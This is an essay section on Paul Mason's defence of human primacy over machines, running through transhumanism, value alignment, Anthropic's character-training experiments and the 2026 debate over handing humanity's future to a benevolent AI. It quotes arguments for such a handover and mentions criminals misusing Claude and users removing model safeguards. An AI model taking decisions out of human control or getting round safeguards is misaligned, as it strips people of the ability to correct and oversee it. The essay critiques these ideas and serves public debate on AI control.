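Mason also told Beatty Garcia, "There is a human essence, and that essence is to change ourselves." A transhumanist can agree with this and add that memory implants and longer lives are the next changes.

Marxists disagree about whether Marxism is compatible with transhumanism. *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?* (Steinhoff and Kjøsen, 2021), the introduction to a *New Proposals* special issue on the subject, lists Mason's own *PostCapitalism* among left-wing works that borrow transhumanist themes such as cyborg augmentation and full automation. In his own article for the issue, Steinhoff argues that Marxism is inherently transhumanist because Marxists refuse to treat nature, including human nature, as fixed. Jeffrey Noonan replies in the same issue that the two movements have incompatible goals, because transhumanists want to overcome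 the limits of organic life while Marxists want to end the oppression of class society.

Self-change is also a poor way to tell people from machines. Kurzweil forecasts AI systems that repeatedly redesign themselves, faster than any human society could reform itself. If the essence of being human were simply to change oneself, those machines would be more human than we are.

Mason avoids this conclusion by giving change a purpose. In The Beaver he says that people could "liberate ourselves from want and transform our own selves in the process", so they change through the struggle for freedom. In RNZ's *Why human beings need to resist the machines* (2019), he bases human nature on "our ability as human beings to free ourselves". Socialist Standard's *Not So Radical* (2020) summarises his radical humanism as achieving freedom by transforming technology and society, and doesn't mention transforming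 bodies. Still, a transhumanist could answer that ageing and death restrict freedom more than any employer does, so Mason needs a more specific argument.

Mason could say that real self-change is collective. He partly does, since he criticises Silicon Valley's utopias for being too individualistic and thinks people alter human nature together, through culture and institutions. Sam Popowich, another contributor to *New Proposals*, argues that transhumanists who keep the ideal of the isolated, self-sufficient individual will recreate alienation at a higher level. But Mason told *The Irish Times* that Marxism is "a doctrine of individual liberation", and his own examples combine individual and collective change. He told *Big Issue North* that women's gains in control over their lives and reproduction since the 1960s are "the most significant change in human power relations". The contraceptive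 pill helped to bring this about, and a woman who takes it chooses to alter her own body.

Another answer depends on who controls the technology. Mason's website says that technology could free people from work, ignorance and much ill health, but "only if it remains under our control". He makes this point about technology in general, so applying it to enhancement is a reconstruction, though an easy one. Steinhoff and Kjøsen mention Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which showed a monkey playing *Pong* through an interface wired to its brain. If a company sold a similar implant and kept control of the software, it could raise the price, change how the implant worked or switch it off. Mason would have good reason to object, but so would a socialist transhumanist. The argument is about ownership, so it would not count against an implant that its user fully controlled.

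A third answer, also a reconstruction, rests on the difference between enhancing people and replacing them. Mason fears that automation will permanently move humanity "to the side." The same could happen within one person if the artificial part of a merged mind, like the one Kurzweil predicts, made all the decisions and the person merely experienced the results. A hearing aid or a drug that sharpened memory would count as enhancement, because the same person would still make the decisions.

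This is the best of the three answers, because it objects to something that fairer ownership wouldn't fix. But it doesn't settle the case of Kurzweil's merger. A functionalist would say that the artificial part is as much the person as the biological part, so no human has given way to a machine. Mason would need to show that the two parts don't form a single self, and a list of human capacities can't show that.

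### Can people simply decide to be human?

On page 190 of the book, in a passage Anderson quotes, Mason instead wants everyone who reads the question "are we already post-human?" to "make a conscious choice: to answer no". People can't choose their biology, so this makes more sense as a commitment than as a factual answer. The commitment is to go on treating human beings as the ones whose rights matter and who are responsible for what happens. He told RNZ that politics is now partly about "deciding what a human being is" and what a human being is worth.

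If Mason relied on a commitment rather than a list of human capacities, he wouldn't have to retreat whenever a machine learned to do something on his list (p. 138). A commitment can also cover newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, who lack several of the listed capacities. People have founded rights on agreement before. The governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 did not share a theory of why people have rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in discussions beforehand, reported that the participants agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

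If human worth rests only on a choice, other people can choose differently. Mason warned RNZ's listeners about enemies of democracy who want to sort people into the worthy and the unworthy. He could oppose their choice but couldn't call it a mistake, though he clearly wants to. The P2P Foundation's reviewer quotes him defending "a universal quality from which inalienable human rights derive", and he told RNZ that secular people are "disarmed" without a theory of human nature. A choice alone would also be a weak answer to a machine that asked why people should control it, since the machine could decide that they shouldn't.

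Mason has a third option besides a unique human capacity and a bare decision. Morgan, in *Species being in the twenty first century*, uses Marx's concept to describe "a social entity who can be harmed and who can flourish". That is a fact about people, and it gives others a reason to protect them even if other things can be harmed too. A nurse's exhaustion matters just as much after a computer has solved a famous problem in mathematics. Mason can therefore defend universal human rights without showing that people are unique. His claim that human beings have primacy over machines needs more support, because it ranks one above the other. If a machine turned out to be conscious and capable of being harmed, he would need a reason for putting people first, and neither the list on page 138 nor the choice on page 190 provides one.

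## Why does Mason refuse to hand decisions to a superior machine?

Even someone who sees nothing unique in human beings may want people to go on governing themselves. Mason appeals to that wish with a thought experiment in the extract from his book. He asks readers to imagine handing every important decision to a machine, then replaces "machine" with "market". In the scenario, the machine governs better than ministers do and needs no supervision, and people would be happier if they learned to anticipate its decisions and behaved accordingly.

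The full argument, which he completes in his interview with Brooks, has four steps:

1. Almost everyone would refuse to let a machine make all their important decisions.
2. For three or four decades, the same people let the market do it. Markets limited what governments could do, and people came to define themselves as "market actors".
3. People who live this way treat citizenship, morality and agency as irrelevant to how the world works. They have no account of their own worth beyond their success in the market.
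4. When a machine asks by what right humans control it, such people will have no answer.

Mason says this history has produced a kind of person he calls the neoliberal self, which he describes in the interview as "hollowed". Prospect's reviewer, who finds the book's diversions baffling, identifies this as its core argument and accepts Mason's definition of neoliberalism as competition extended to every part of life. The reviewer also distinguishes the danger that machines might watch and nudge people on behalf of an elite from the danger that they might one day do so for reasons of their own. People who think of themselves as cogs might comply in either case.

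The last step is stronger than it needs to be. People can refuse to obey a machine without a theory of human worth, because knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a brilliant economist has no authority over neighbours who manage their money badly. But a critic could object that humans have no right to rule the machine either, and Mason would then need his claim that people come first.

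### Is the market really like a machine?

People never handed all their decisions to the market. The British state spent at least a third of national income throughout the period Mason describes. In spring 2020, a year after his book came out, governments ordered shops and factories to close, and the British government paid the wages of millions of people who had no work. Most people accepted this within days, despite having been trained for decades to obey the market.

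Mason's account of the far right raises a similar difficulty. He thinks the religion of the market collapsed and that nationalism and misogyny took its place. But voters who ignored most economists' warnings about Brexit don't look like people who have forgotten how to disobey. Mason's answer is that a hollowed self has no defence against racism either, so these voters stopped obeying the market only to obey nationalism. That may describe some of them, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both obedience and revolt count as evidence for it.

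Markets also differ from machines because prices depend on what many people choose. If enough people stop buying, the price falls, and a parliament can rewrite the property and contract laws that markets depend on. A superintelligence might keep making decisions after everyone had stopped agreeing with it. This difference makes Mason's warning more urgent, but it weakens his claim that the market prepared people for machine control. Accepting a price is a different habit from accepting an order, although a worker whose factory has just closed may not feel the difference.

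People also defer to experts without losing their agency. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, but the patient agreed to the operation, could have asked for a second opinion and can sue if it goes wrong. The surgeon also has no say in the patient's marriage or vote. Mason's thought experiment has the machine make every important decision, and he mentions no way for people to reclaim them. That is largely why the thought experiment is persuasive, and it would be much less so if the machine only gave advice.

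Software already makes many small decisions for people. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of recent arguments about giving AI control, treats it as obvious that some decision-making power will go to AI and gives an ordinary session with a coding assistant as an example. People can easily take back any one of these decisions. But if they delegate so many that nobody remembers how to do the work, they will still have the right to take decisions back but no longer be able to use it.

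Refusal can also do harm. Suppose a machine could spend a hospital's budget in a way that saved two hundred more patients a year than the officials' own plan. If the officials kept to their plan, they would preserve human control, but those patients would die. Mason could answer that officials should hear the machine's advice, question it and usually follow it. That would save most of the patients and leave people in charge, provided the officials could understand the advice and had time to consider it.

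### Can a machine learn virtue?

In the extract, Mason also says people must place intelligent machines under human control "and programme them to achieve human values". Otherwise, he warns, the machines will serve the values of Putin, Trump and Xi. AI researchers call the programming task value alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals and values that lead to good outcomes for people.

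Mason thinks the choice of moral theory matters a great deal. Utilitarians judge an action by how much happiness it produces overall. He told Brooks that an AI given this philosophy and asked how to run society would "just invent an aerosol full of morphine" and squirt it up everyone's nose. The example works against the simplest kind of utilitarianism, which counts only pleasant feelings. Many utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences instead, and most people would prefer not to spend their lives drugged. But an AI might change what people prefer, so their theory also needs some protection for how people form their preferences.

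Mason's alternative is virtue ethics, which comes from Aristotle and asks what character and way of life let a human being flourish. He told Big Issue North that the answer to AI is full-blown moral philosophy rather than the bullet points of technology companies' ethics committees. Virtue ethics easily rules out the aerosol, because for Aristotle flourishing is something people do, over a whole life and using their reason, so a contented person in a morphine haze isn't flourishing. The theory also suits Mason because it needs an account of human nature, which he already has.

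Mason is not alone in turning to virtue ethics. According to the Carnegie Council (2022), conservatives largely took over the theory in the later twentieth century, but philosophers of technology have since adopted it, with Shannon Vallor often seen as their leader. Its supporters still disagree about which virtues are central and who counts as a model of them. Aristotle defended slavery, so Mason has to correct Aristotle's views before asking a machine to learn from them.

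Jonnie Wolf, reviewing the book for The Guardian, objects that Mason leaves out duty-based ethics, the tradition associated with Immanuel Kant, in which some acts are wrong even when they would have good results. The omission is odd in a book about universal rights, because a right not to be tortured is most easily understood as a duty on everyone else, which holds even if torture would help somebody flourish. Duties would also be useful in a machine, because a rule such as "never deceive the people you work for" is easier to check than "be wise".

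Wolf also points to Mason's remark that outcome-based ethics "should be easy to code". Mason's own aerosol example suggests otherwise. A programmer can easily write code that increases a number, but it is very hard to find a number that represents a good life, and a capable machine will exploit whatever the programmer left out. Mason's theory would have the same problem if engineers turned flourishing into a score.

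Companies have begun to try something closer to Aristotle's method of forming character through practice and good examples. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits.

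These results partly support Mason, since advice and good examples carried over to new situations better than drilling did. But Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Aristotle would not have called that virtue, because he thought a just person acts from a firm and stable character. By that standard, somebody who is honest only in familiar situations hasn't yet become honest.

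If a machine did gain real practical wisdom, it would judge each case for itself, and people would have less reason to overrule it as its judgment improved. This is a difficulty for Mason, because he wants both good machines and human control.

### Acts of defiance and a basic income

Mason's political programme mainly concerns the companies that own the machines. According to Big Issue North, he wants to break up the private monopolies that hoard information and replace them with non-profit companies or public utilities. He also wants individuals to regain control of their data and everyone to receive a basic income.

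He also recommends small acts of defiance. He told Brooks about a report that the sandwich chain Pret a Manger sent mystery customers to its shops and docked a whole shift's pay if one worker failed to smile. Mason suggests that customers tell the staff they would rather deal with each other as human beings. He complains that automated checkouts at the newsagent WH Smith always prompt him to buy a Toblerone, and he would support legal limits on how far companies may nudge people.

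Wolf doubts that such measures would be enough against superhuman AI. That seems right if the machine already exists and has its own aims, since small refusals, such as declining the chocolate, would hardly hinder it. But laws and public ownership could affect whether anyone builds that machine, and on what terms. The small acts are best understood as practice, because people who never refuse a trivial instruction may find it harder to refuse an important one. Mason has no evidence that the habit carries over, though, and it might well not, just as character training often fails to carry over in Claude.

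Another reviewer, Glaser, accuses Mason of fearing machines while basing his utopia on automation. Mason did tell Brooks that his alternative to the far right is "a decisively automated workless, classless society", in which people would fill their free hours with unpaid and perhaps more fulfilling activity. The obvious reply is that Mason objects to machines making decisions but not to machines doing work, such as washing clothes.

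The reply is incomplete. Running an automated economy means deciding what to produce, where to send it and what to do when supplies run short, and someone with no part in the work would struggle to supervise those decisions. Mason says skilled workers controlled the factories for almost a century, but they could do so because the factories could not run without them. People in a workless society could still vote, but they could not strike, so they would lose one of their main ways of making a government or an owner listen. Mason's plan therefore needs strong political institutions to replace the power that workers get from being necessary.

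### Mason on AI since 2023

Mason has since become more concerned with the owners of AI. In *The artificial intelligence bubble, the debt crisis and the threat of war*, Mason (2025) calculates that ten loss-making start-ups gained a trillion dollars in value within a year. He describes a circular flow of money in which the chip maker Nvidia sells chips at high prices and invests the profits in companies such as OpenAI. He expects a crash, which could come if models stop improving, the money runs out or the promised productivity gains never arrive. Models have kept improving quickly since he wrote.

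Mason also insists that his theory of postcapitalism has always depended on ordinary computers and networks, not on artificial general intelligence. These make it possible to copy a song or an aircraft engine's design for almost nothing. He argued in 2015 that this would lead either to extreme monopolies or, if people could defeat them, to islands of non-profit production based on sharing.

He applies the theory to AI in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, an article in The New World written the week after Anthropic reported that criminals linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a cyberattack. Mason cites the view of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that wages could collapse if people can only do tasks up to a certain complexity while AI has no such limit. But he writes that "long before any machine out-thinks us", the owners of digital technology will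 have more power over society than any monopolist or dictator of the past two centuries.

His solution is to weaken their property rights. Society would reward the creators of an information product and then treat it as a public good. That would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but it could make AI harder to control. Anthropic could detect the attack because the criminals were using its service. If anyone could copy and run an equally capable model, no company would monitor its use, and users could remove its safeguards. Mason sets aside "risk, criminality and safety" as separate issues, but here they conflict with his economics.

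### The handover debate of late 2026

People who build AI now discuss a practical proposal very close to Mason's thought experiment. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. This person would have preferred a different outcome but thought this one better than everyone dying. Teslo calls the view "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to AI.

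Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander defending a version of this idea. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and he suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent.

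Those are strong practical objections, but Alexander has already assumed that the first one can be met. Mason needs an objection that applies even to a perfectly benevolent machine, and his view of human nature gives him one. If being human means changing ourselves and our world, people lose a central part of their lives when something else arranges their world for them, however pleasant the arrangement. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers offer another reason when they argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's comfort depends on the master's goodwill. An AI that shared Mason's values might decline Alexander's request and leave people to govern themselves, but their freedom to do so would still depend on its permission.

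It is unclear how many people want a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied supporting it, but Williams finds the denial unconvincing. Williams also reports that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public.

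Mason always expected people to reject the idea of handing decisions to a machine when asked directly. He fears that they will accept it in practice, which an opinion poll can't measure. The idea's unpopularity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against his prediction that hollowed-out people would accept the case for the machine.

The resignation inside the AI industry fits Mason's argument better. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described to an audience at Harvard a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. He urged the audience to reject the consensus, and published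 the lecture as a personal view in *The Silent Consensus*. This resignation is what Mason means by fatalism, though the engineers who feel it are highly paid and have more influence over the outcome than almost anyone.

Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing under the name roon, who suggests that organisations drift towards the machine world whatever their original goals, because for decades those that gave more of themselves to it have done better than those that held back. If so, the market does push people towards machine control, but through competition. A company director who firmly believes in human dignity would feel the same pressure as one who has lost that belief, and a better theory of human nature would not relieve it for either.

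Resistance has also grown. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, responds to Alexander's essay and to smaller cases of people giving way to AI, such as a speaker whose slides Claude had obviously written. Marshall (2026), in the Time article *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that people could soon hand key decisions across global society to machines. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that they want AI labs to agree on the limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

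On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he proposes four guardrails, which Britain would try to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The people in Mason's thought experiment give up the power to step in, which the surgeon's patient has. Burnham also says that elected governments should shape the future of AI, which is close to Mason's demand.

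Nobody has yet explained how people would keep that power over something much cleverer than they are. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwelcome but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. In The New World, Mason mentions the war on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, but he would rather redesign the economy around such machines. His approach therefore requires a machine that can run the power stations and still obey people who have lost their jobs to it.
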